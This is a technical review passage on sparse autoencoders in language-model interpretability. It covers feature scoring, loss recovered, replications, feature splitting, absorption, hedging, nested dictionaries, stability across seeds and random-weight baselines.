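| DNA sequences | 0.80 | DNA is a tiny part of what activates it | The score misses sequences with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Responds to several non-English languages | The feature misses "al-" and some character fragments |
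| Hebrew script | 0.55 | The same neuron as for Arabic | Another feature probably handles the first part of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | Also responds to code, HTML and parts of web addresses | The score counts other unusual strings as base64 |

The correlation for base64 is low partly because of how the score works. It treats base64 as a random string of 64 possible characters, each with a probability of 1/64. Any two-character token made of letters and digits then gets a positive score if it accounts for less than 1 in 4,096 tokens, and many ordinary abbreviations are that rare. Hexadecimal numbers, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, also score highly, but the SAE has a separate feature for them. The base64 feature also doesn't fire on single digits within base64 strings, which a different learned feature covers.

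The DNA feature shows the same problem more clearly, because one can check the disagreements by eye. The score counts only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G as DNA. In the examples the researchers displayed, the feature fired on several strings that don't fit this definition, and in all but two of these cases the text did indicate DNA. For example, "TGG AGT" is DNA written with a space, and "5'-" conventionally comes before a sequence. That prefix isn't DNA, but ablating the feature there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. The feature does sometimes miss the first few tokens of a sequence.

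The correlations are therefore a rough guide to how good each feature is, and comparing them is risky. The four features are also unusually easy cases. Bricken and colleagues chose them because a simple rule about characters can identify the text each one responds to. They point out that such a rule would be hard to write for text about fantasy games, for example.

### How interpretable is a typical feature?

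To check whether the rest of the dictionary was as good, Bricken and colleagues scored a random sample of features and neurons by hand. They drew examples from 11 equal intervals between zero and each unit's maximum activation. In earlier work, they had looked mainly at the strongest activations, where many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning.

The annotator first formed an interpretation from the unit's activations and from the tokens it makes more likely. The score is the sum of

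- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3),
- how well the tokens that activate the unit fit it (0 to 5),
- how well the tokens that the unit promotes fit it (0 to 3), and
- how specific it is (0 to 3).

When some of the promoted tokens don't fit, the unit can get one point back if those tokens have clearly smaller weights than the ones that fit. The maximum score is 14.

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without being told which were which. The median score for feature intervals was 12, and the researchers considered a unit quite interpretable if it scored above 8. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

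The gap is so wide that the small sample is probably less of a concern than the scoring. Jermyn did all of it and had helped write the rubric. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because features fire much less often than neurons, and Jermyn could probably have guessed the type of many units from that. In random text used for another test, the average feature was inactive on 88% of tokens and the average neuron on 54%. The rubric's points for specificity also favor units that fire rarely.

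A neuron that scores 0 is hard to interpret, but superposition isn't necessarily the reason. Neurons stayed polysemantic even in models that Bricken and colleagues trained to have no superposition.

Weak activations fit the interpretations less well. Some features were consistent over their whole range, while others were consistent over the top 60% and quickly became harder to interpret below that. Most activations are weak, so a typical feature is usually active in the range where its label is least reliable. Weak activations may fit less well because the learned direction is slightly off. A unit whose encoder points 10 degrees away from the right direction can pick up as much as 17% of the strength of a feature at right angles to that direction, which would look like a weak, unrelated activation.

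### Scoring with a language model

Hand scoring is too slow for thousands of features, so Bricken and colleagues also used Anthropic's language model Claude 2. They showed it 49 short examples for each unit, with the activations marked, and asked for a brief explanation. In a separate conversation, Claude used only the explanation to predict the unit's activation on every token of 60 new examples of nine tokens each. The score is the rank correlation between the 540 predicted activations and the actual ones, so it measures only whether Claude puts them in the right order.

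Twenty of the 60 examples contained the tokens that most strongly activate the unit, but in other contexts. These examples help distinguish a feature for "the" in texts on machine learning from one that fires on every "the". Features scored considerably higher than neurons.

Half of the 60 examples come from text that activates the unit, a far larger share than in ordinary text. When the researchers weighted the examples to correct for this, many of the features' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. The low scores don't necessarily mean that the explanations were bad. A typical feature fires on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so after the correction almost all the weight falls on tokens where the right answer is zero. An explanation that wrongly predicts activity on even 1% of these tokens would produce at least ten false alarms for every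 real activation. The uncorrected score is therefore a better test of whether an explanation describes the feature's activations, but it doesn't show that the explanation could reliably detect the feature in ordinary text.

A further test checked whether the explanations also predicted which tokens a feature promotes. Claude received the same explanation and a list of 100 tokens, and judged whether each could plausibly come next when the feature fires. Half the tokens were random. The other half ranked from about 10th to 60th among those the feature promotes most. Higher-ranked tokens were left out because Claude had already seen the top ten when writing the explanation. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

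The 74% figure may underestimate some features. One feature fires on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations, and strongly promotes only the period that comes next. The tokens ranked 10th to 60th for such a feature are mostly interference, so no explanation could predict them. But a 50-50 mix of promoted and random tokens is an easy test for a feature such as Arabic script, whose promoted tokens look unlike nearly everything else.

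All these scores depend on Claude's explanation as well as on the feature, so a good feature with a bad explanation scores poorly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids this by leaving the explanation out. A language model gets five passages, four of which activate the feature at a similar strength, and has to pick the one that doesn't. The paper reports results separately for each tenth of the activation range, so good results on strong activations can't mask poor results on weak ones.

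### How much of the layer do the features explain?

A dictionary could contain thousands of interpretable features and still leave out most of what the MLP does. Bricken and colleagues call this the question they are least able to answer. Their main measure is the loss recovered. They replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the transformer's predictions became. Let L be the transformer's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ its loss with the MLP's activations set to zero. Then

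loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

The main SAE, with 4,096 units, recovered 79% of the increase in loss caused by zeroing the MLP, and the largest, with 131,072 units, recovered 94.5%. For example, if the normal loss were 3.0 and zeroing the MLP raised it to 4.0, a reconstruction with a loss of 3.21 would recover 79%.

However, the human scores come from the smaller SAE, so the 94.5% figure does not describe the features that Jermyn found interpretable. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* argues that a wide dictionary is crucial for recovering much of the loss with few active units, and notes that the paper mainly analyzes a narrow one.

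The percentages also overstate how well the features reconstruct the layer. Zeroing the MLP may damage the model unusually badly, which would make almost any reconstruction look good by comparison. Bricken and colleagues say in an appendix that they consider the result an overestimate. In informal experiments, transformers they trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages. A layer with far fewer neurons can therefore provide most of the full layer's benefit, and the remaining 21% may contain much of its complexity.

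They expect that remainder to consist of a long tail of rare features. Each rare feature affects few tokens, so recovering each additional percentage point takes more features than the last. A feature that fires once in a million tokens barely changes the average loss, even if it matters a great deal on that one token.

Loss recovered also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the features. Nobody would learn anything from an SAE that copied each of the 512 neurons into its own unit, but it would recover 100% of the loss, because the neurons' activations are never negative and would pass through the ReLU unchanged. The measure is useful only together with the number of active units and some evidence that those units are interpretable.

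A stricter test would replace the activations with values predicted from the written explanations, then measure how much of the model's performance the explanations capture, counting any errors at weak activations. Bricken and colleagues did not run this test. They estimated in 2023 that a simple version with 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens.

### A replication on another one-layer model

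Neel Nanda, who was not part of the team, repeated the experiment on a different one-layer transformer in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. This model has 2,048 neurons and a residual stream of width 512. It uses a GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, and was trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. The SAE had 16,384 units, again an expansion factor of 8. Training it on 2 billion tokens took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

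The main findings held up. The SAE recovered 92% of the loss, and six of the first eight features that Nanda examined seemed interpretable. One fired on headlines and titles, and promoted tokens that begin with a capital letter. Another fired on phrases such as "and I", and promoted "'ll". Eight features are too few for a precise estimate of the interpretable share, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The eight also exclude the large group of units that almost never fire.

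Nanda also measured a fairer baseline, replacing each neuron's activation with its average instead of zero, which alone recovers 25% of the loss. Relative to that baseline, the SAE recovers (92 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 89%. If the average did equally well in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, their 79% would become 72%. The original 92% and 79% are hard to compare because the models, training data and sparsity penalties all differed.

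In the replication, Nanda also calculated how much of each feature direction's squared length comes from its largest neuron weights. About 4% of the features lay mostly along a single neuron and another 4% along a small group of up to ten, while the remaining 92%, like the Arabic feature, were spread more widely. The weights still had many more extreme values than a randomly rotated direction would have, so the neurons are special coordinates. Nanda cautions that noise in the learned directions could make features look more spread out than they are.

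The biggest difference was that about 60% of the units hardly ever fired, compared with 11% that were dead or very rare in the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues. Removing all these rare units lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%. The units' encoder weights nearly all pointed in the same direction. Nanda tried to prevent this by keeping the encoder at right angles to that direction, but the rare units then clustered around a new direction.

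A commenter on the post suggested that these units were slowly dying. A unit that does nothing useful can reduce the L1 penalty by firing less, and one direction may achieve this best, so all such units would move toward it. If training rules out that direction, they move to the next best. The units never quite die because their weights change only when they fire, so the process slows as they fire less often. Nanda found this persuasive. It would also explain why the shared direction had no recognizable meaning but reappeared with a new random seed.

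The difference may have arisen partly because Nanda gave rarely firing units new random weights instead of using the more elaborate resampling method, and partly because a bug let the lengths of the decoder directions drift from 1.

Nanda also noticed that an SAE trained on neuron activations has to reconstruct many dimensions that can't affect the model's output. The MLP's second matrix turns 2,048 numbers into 512, so it discards three-quarters of the dimensions of the activation vector. The same is true of the original experiment, where 512 neurons feed a residual stream of width 128. Nanda suggested training SAEs on the output of the MLP instead.

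### Features that trigger one another

Many of the learned features in the original experiment respond to a kind of text, such as DNA, or to a particular token in a particular kind of text. One fires on "the" in mathematical writing and promotes words such as "denominator" and "latter". It also fires on adjectives such as "special", which is consistent with predicting the rest of a noun phrase. In a one-layer model, one can describe every feature both by what activates it and by what it predicts.

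When the transformer generates text, the tokens that one feature promotes can activate another feature at the next step. Bricken and colleagues compare the resulting chains to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. The shortest chain has a single feature that promotes tokens which activate it again. The base64 feature, for example, promotes tokens such as "zA", which are also base64.

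Two features alternate in variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One fires on the words in capitals and promotes an underscore, and the other fires on the underscore and promotes another word in capitals. Tamil text shows a similar pattern because the tokenizer splits most Tamil characters into two tokens. One feature fires on the first half of a character and promotes the second half, and another fires on the second half and promotes the start of a new character.

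A chain of four features produces simple HTML, the code behind web pages:

1. One fires on the opening bracket of a tag and predicts the tag's name, such as "div".
2. One fires on the name and predicts the closing bracket.
3. One fires on the closing bracket and predicts a line break or other white space.
4. One fires on the white space and predicts the opening bracket of the next tag.

These chains differ from ordinary circuits inside a network because the features are connected only through the text the model generates. The transformer was trained to predict the next token in human text, not to coordinate features. The chains form because brackets, names and spaces follow one another in the training data.

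The HTML chain is also simplified. It comes from the smallest SAE, with 512 units for 512 neurons, and omits what happens when a tag contains a link or other attributes. Larger dictionaries divide the same behavior among more features, which makes the chains more accurate but harder to follow. Bricken and colleagues give examples of the chains but do not measure how much of the model's output the chains account for.

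One chain of features appears only in the larger dictionaries. Its features fire on successive parts of "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", a phrase common in software licenses, with each promoting the next. They seem to be either on or off and respond to almost nothing else. This resembles the toy networks of Henighan and colleagues, which stored individual training examples when trained on only a few. It suggests that the transformer has memorized the phrase, and that even a layer with 512 neurons can store something this specific.

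## Do the features change with dictionary size or random seed?

Yes, they change with both. Larger dictionaries often divide a broad feature into narrower ones, and SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds can differ in more than half of their units. However, many features, especially those that fire often, reappear across sizes and seeds. It is less clear whether the rest would become consistent with larger dictionaries and better training, or whether a model has no single correct list of features.

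### How features split

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same 512 neurons and found that features became more specific as the dictionary grew, a pattern they call feature splitting. For example, the 512-unit dictionary has one base64 feature, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-unit dictionary has three, which together cover roughly the same tokens, and the 16,384-unit dictionary has many more.

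One of the three features fires more on letters and another fires more on digits. They promote mostly the same tokens, but the digit feature promotes digits much less, because the tokenizer merges neighboring digits. It would split "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", and would never separate the "8" from the "9". So one token of digits can't follow another, even in a random string.

The third feature responds more strongly to base64 strings that encode ordinary text in ASCII, a standard character code. The first clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers checked this by decoding the examples that most strongly activate each feature, and only the third feature's examples contained readable text.

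As the dictionary grows, features for "the" split by subject matter. In the smallest dictionary, the feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes general terms such as "denominator". The dictionary with 16,384 units has one feature for "the" in machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The splits don't form a simple tree, because a narrow feature can combine parts of several broader ones.

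Splitting also explains some features that at first looked like errors. Small dictionaries contain many features that fire on every occurrence of a single token, such as the "P" that begins "Pattern" when the tokenizer splits the word. These looked like errors because the transformer can learn what usually follows a token from the embedding and unembedding alone, without using its MLP. In larger dictionaries, the "P" feature splits into many features that the small dictionary had merged, which fire on "P" in different contexts and affect the output differently.

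### Is there a correct number of features?

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features". Many of these would lie close together, and a smaller dictionary would cover each group of neighboring features with one broader feature. If so, the exact number of units matters less than it seems to, and a small dictionary can summarize a large one.

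Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that larger SAEs converge on a canonical set of units. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 units, and moved units from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of the added units improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already had a similar unit, so the same information was counted twice. Units whose cosine similarity to every unit in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction.

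They also argue that the units of large SAEs are often combinations of simpler features. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE can describe every colored shape using six units with two active at a time, or using nine units, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The L1 penalty also favors the combinations, because a single "blue square" unit needs less total activation than separate "blue" and "square" units. An SAE with enough units may therefore learn the nine combinations even if the network represents color and shape separately.

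Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a unit for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts it found generally resembled units from smaller SAEs. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that best suits the task.

These results are good evidence that making an SAE larger doesn't by itself produce a complete list of basic features, but much weaker evidence that no such list exists. The example of colors and shapes assumes six true features and shows how the preference for sparsity leads the SAE away from them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a basic set of features exists.

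### Absorption

Sparsity can also stop the unit for a general feature from firing in some cases where the feature is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with four units on four known features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then made feature B occur only with feature A, just as the word "short" occurs only where "starts with S" is true. The unit for A stopped firing whenever B was present, and the unit for B pointed along the sum of the two directions. The researchers call this feature absorption.

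The L1 penalty explains the result. When A and B are both present with strength 1, separate units have a total activation of 2. One unit along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41. When A occurs alone, the activation is 1 either way, so absorption lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy. Absorption works here because B never occurs alone. If it did, reconstructing it from the combined direction would require subtracting A, and activations can't be negative.

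The same thing happened in an SAE with about 16,000 units trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. One unit fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", which activates a separate unit. Ablating the "short" unit reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that unit's direction, ablating the unit had little effect. The "short" unit had therefore taken over the first-letter information.

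Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the general unit does not fire at all and one other unit clearly dominates. Absorption is a particular concern when using a unit as a detector, for example for deception, because the cases it misses are hard to predict from the examples on which it fires.

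### Hedging

A different problem with a narrow dictionary is that one unit can mix features that occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this feature hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they trained an SAE with only one unit on two orthogonal features, the first of which was present 25% of the time. When the second feature was independent of the first, the unit matched the first feature. When the second appeared only alongside the first, in a fifth of the first's occurrences, the unit also included some of the second feature, with a weight about a quarter as large.

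Reconstruction error is enough to explain the mixture. Leave out the biases and the penalty, and tilt the unit's direction by an angle θ from the first feature toward the second. The first feature occurs alone with probability 0.20 and both occur with probability 0.05, so the expected squared error is

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

The error is 0.05 with no tilt and falls to a minimum of about 0.038 at 13 degrees, where the second feature's weight is 0.24 times the first's, close to the ratio the trained SAE learned. A larger L1 penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, because the second feature appears only with the first, so mixing it in doesn't make the unit fire more often. If two features appear together less often than chance, the unit mixes in a negative amount of the second.

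To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 units to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old units had been hedging, their directions should change along those of the new units, because the new units take over features that had been mixed into the old ones. The old units' directions changed in this way more than chance would predict. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer, but some hedging remained at 65,536, the largest size tested. No choice of size can eliminate both hedging and absorption, because absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow and hedging gets worse as they shrink.

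### Nested dictionaries

One proposed remedy is to train several sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the units in a fixed order and add up the reconstruction errors of nested dictionaries:

Σₘ |h − ĥₘ|²

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m units only, and the sum runs over dictionary sizes such as 128, 512 and 2,048. The early units have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, which pushes them toward general features. If a general unit stopped firing on "short", the smaller dictionaries, which have no unit for that word, would reconstruct its activations badly.

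A four-layer transformer trained on children's stories showed the problem the researchers were trying to solve. An ordinary SAE with 300 units had one that fired on female words and names, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 units, the corresponding unit no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own unit. On synthetic features arranged in a tree, an ordinary SAE's general units also failed to fire on some specific cases, while the nested SAE kept the general features active and recovered nearly the right directions.

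On Gemma 2 2B, nested SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary SAEs and were better at detecting and removing particular concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. As the dictionary grew, their performance on such tasks often held steady or improved, while other designs often got worse.

But the inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general unit's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore reduced the weight of the inner dictionaries in the loss. In a model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained five nested dictionaries with 128 to 32,768 units and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This beat both ordinary and equally weighted nested SAEs on several measures,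 though one measure of concept removal improved with higher inner weights, which they couldn't fully explain. They don't expect a single weighting to suit every feature.

Nesting also doesn't guarantee that two training runs will find the same features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Different seeds

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and an SAE on each. For every feature in the first SAE, they found the feature in the second whose activations on the same text correlated most strongly with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features had a slight advantage because each could match any of 4,096 units, while each neuron could match only 512, but the gap in correlation is large enough to suggest that the SAEs found something the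 two transformers had in common.

The features' output weights agreed less well than their activations. For the Arabic feature and its match, the activations had a correlation of 0.91 and the logit weights only 0.23. Both features strongly promote Arabic tokens, but the small interference weights on the rest of the vocabulary differ between the models. In the most extreme case, the "pone" feature and its match, the activations had a correlation of 0.98 but the logit weights were negatively correlated, even though both features strongly promote a period. The effect on other tokens may hardly matter if they are already very unlikely. When the researchers instead multiplied each activation by the logit weight of the token that came next, the resulting similarities largely agreed with those based on activations.

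Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the model fixed and changed only the SAE's seed. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 units on an MLP in the language model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Both were TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations for each input and need no L1 penalty. They paired the units of one SAE one to one with those of the other to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

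Two SAEs trained on Pythia with different random seeds shared only 42% of their units. Two SAEs with 131,072 units trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of unmatched units fell slowly as more SAEs were trained on Pythia, and with nine, about 35% of an SAE's units still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these units had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single SAE probably misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but not a universal list of the features the model uses.

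Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the units that don't reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 units on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. About 52% of the units were stable, meaning that at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a similar direction. About 10% were unstable, with a similar direction in at most 5% of the others. The unstable units fired less than half as often as the stable ones and responded more to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing a set of unstable units harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

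The unstable directions were more reproducible as a group than individually. They lay mostly in a smaller part of the activation space that was similar from one SAE to the next. This overlap is weak evidence by itself, because the unstable directions still effectively occupied about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and any two regions that large overlap considerably by chance. A classifier trained to recognize the unstable directions of one SAE worked almost as well on those of another, which is stronger evidence.

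Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to show how this could arise. They placed 100 feature directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in the same plane, and trained SAEs on sums of eight features. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but units for the 20 features in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions in a plane can reconstruct the data about equally well, so the seed determines which set the SAE learns. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable unit in a real model.

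With more training, the share of unstable units fell, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference. An SAE with an L1 penalty, like the ones used on the one-layer transformer, had 0.3% unstable units, compared with 9.8% for a TopK SAE with about as many active units. But the L1 SAE explained less of the variance of the activations (83% compared with 89%). Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more consistent, so their low consistency figures for TopK SAEs may not apply to the earlier experiments.

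### Do the studies conflict?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report the most encouraging results in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on each of two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 units, 73% in one model and 69% in the other had a match in every larger SAE. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 60% and 66%.

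| Study | SAEs compared | Requirement for a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Two transformers with different seeds, 4,096 units each | Most correlated activations | Median correlation 0.72 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Same model, two seeds, 32,768 units each | One-to-one, encoder and decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Same model, 96 seeds, 16,384 units each | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 with any unit | 52% stable, 10% unstable |
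| Peng and colleagues | Same model, 4,096 units against five larger sizes | One-to-one, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | About 70% in every larger SAE |

These figures mostly measure different things. A small SAE has room mainly for common features, which are the easiest to find again, and a larger SAE offers more candidates for a match. Seventy percent of 4,096 directions is about 2,900, or 2% of a dictionary with 131,072 units. So nearly all of a small SAE's features could reappear in a large one even if most of the large one's units depended on the seed.

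Peng and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of pattern. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" features and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the proof guarantees recovery of only a number of features proportional to the square root of the dictionary size, or about 64 for a dictionary of 4,096, ignoring constants, but SAEs recovered a much larger share in their simulations.

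General features lost to splitting should also return in larger dictionaries. With one unit, an SAE might represent pets in general. With two, it might do best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", because each text then needs only one active unit. With three, it can have separate units for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Something similar happened with text that begins with the letter "a". In the smallest SAE, a general "a" unit fired on 88% of texts beginning with "ap". With 2,048 units, the general unit fired on only 34% of them, because a separate "ap" unit fired on the rest. With 131,072 units, a general unit fired on 93%, even though there was still a separate "ap" unit.

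However, the larger SAEs also had more active units, with k rising from 32 to 128. When the researchers gave the small SAEs as many active units as the largest, the general feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes, so too few active units may be a bigger cause of splitting than dictionary size. This makes k hard to choose, because both studies of seeds found that a larger k made TopK SAEs less consistent across seeds.

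The 0.7 threshold also allows rather loose matches, since it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If "pet" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of equal length, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "pet". A unit that fires only on dogs and has this sum as its direction could therefore count as a match for the general pet unit. Comparing activations is less likely to produce this error, so the 60% and 66% figures are better evidence of whether the features themselves persist.

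The studies disagree about what happens at larger scale. Paulo and Belrose find that the share of units that agree across seeds falls as dictionaries grow, and they suggest that SAEs diverge. Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs to recover more of the true features, given a suitable k. A falling share doesn't rule this out, because the number of shared units can still rise. For example, 42% of 32,768 is about 14,000 units, while 30% of 131,072 is about 39,000, although those figures come from different models. A better test would train SAEs of many sizes from several seeds on one language model and count the features that all the seeds find. If the count kept rising with dictionary size, that would support the idea that larger dictionaries gradually uncover a fixed set of features. If it levelled off as dictionaries grew, the additional units would more likely reflect arbitrary choices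 in training.

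## Do the features reflect the trained model, or the text and the method?

The features reflect the trained model, the text and the method, and common evaluation scores do not separate these influences well. SAEs find readable features even in transformers with random weights, and SAEs whose directions are partly random score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. Better evidence that some learned features reflect the trained model comes mainly from their effects on the output and from features that cannot be identified from any single token, such as the position of a chess piece.

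An SAE can learn a pattern that the model doesn't use, because activations depend on the text as well as on the model's weights. Words such as "plaintiff" and "defendant" occur mostly in legal text, and an SAE could turn the resulting pattern in the activations into a readable feature for legal text, whether or not the model uses it. SAEs are also trained to keep only a few units active at a time, which could produce specific-looking features from many kinds of data.

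### Shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer and training an SAE on the result. Shuffling keeps the individual weights but removes the arrangement that training gave them. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on parts of LaTeX documents or code, but the researchers couldn't work out what those parts had in common. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone does.

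They also argue that the text alone can't explain why a feature's effect on the output matches the text it fires on, as the Arabic feature's does. But these effects show only that the model uses the information in a direction, not that the direction is one of the model's own features. For example, a direction halfway between an Arabic feature and a Hebrew feature would fire on both scripts and make both more likely in the output.

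### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on much larger models. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 units per dimension, 32 of them active at a time. They compared five versions of each model:

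- the trained model;
- the model at initialization, before any training;
- a model whose weights are all random, with the same mean and variance in each matrix as in the trained model;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding;
- a control with trained weights that receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent embedding.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 units per SAE. It then used only the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activate the unit. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correct example above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The researchers also trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two smaller models and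 got similar results.

The features themselves differed between the trained and random models. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one unit fired on "trainers" and another on "papers". Such units are easy to explain, so they score well. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each unit's strongest activations were spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a unit that fires on one token and 3 bits for a unit that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally lower in the random models, where units did not become more complex in later layers. Only the trained model had units that responded to many tokens and still matched their explanations well.

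Both studies found mostly simple, single-token features in random models, so they agree more than the scores suggest. Bricken and colleagues asked whether the remaining features made sense, while a unit that detects one word gets full credit under the automated score.

In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions did score lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific units, which are easier to explain. But SAEs with only two units per dimension and four active units scored about as well on the one-billion-parameter model, so the number of units is probably not the whole explanation. The choice of layer may also contribute, because the residual stream starts from the token's embedding, which makes information about the current token easy to find there, even in a random model.

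A random network can also preserve sparse structure that is already in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature values and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix R gives

Rx = (RD)z

The values in z are exactly as sparse as before, and only the directions have changed. An SAE could then recover features that the network neither learned nor computed. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks with a ReLU can make their inputs look sparser, even when the inputs are Gaussian noise. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

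They conclude that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing beyond what a random transformer would provide. Arguably, the SAEs interpreted the random models correctly, because those models mostly pass on the identity of each token.

### SAEs with partly random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They used three baselines. The first fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains the rest. The second lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The third fixes the encoder weights and trains only the thresholds and the decoder.

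The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds. The SAEs had 73,728 units, with 160 active on average. The number of active units can vary between inputs because these were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch.

| Evaluation | Fully trained | Directions kept near start | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
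| Detecting a concept with the best unit | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Detecting a concept with the best five units | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In a test of written explanations, where guessing gives 0.5, the SAE whose directions were kept near their initial values scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, but this compares trained SAEs with the best baseline for each evaluation, and no single baseline matched them on every evaluation. Guessing also gives 0.5 when detecting concepts, so the drop from 0.72 to 0.66 removes more than a quarter of the SAE's advantage over guessing. Across all the models and layers tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-unit detection and 20 of 30 on editing, and they explained significantly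 more variance in all 30.

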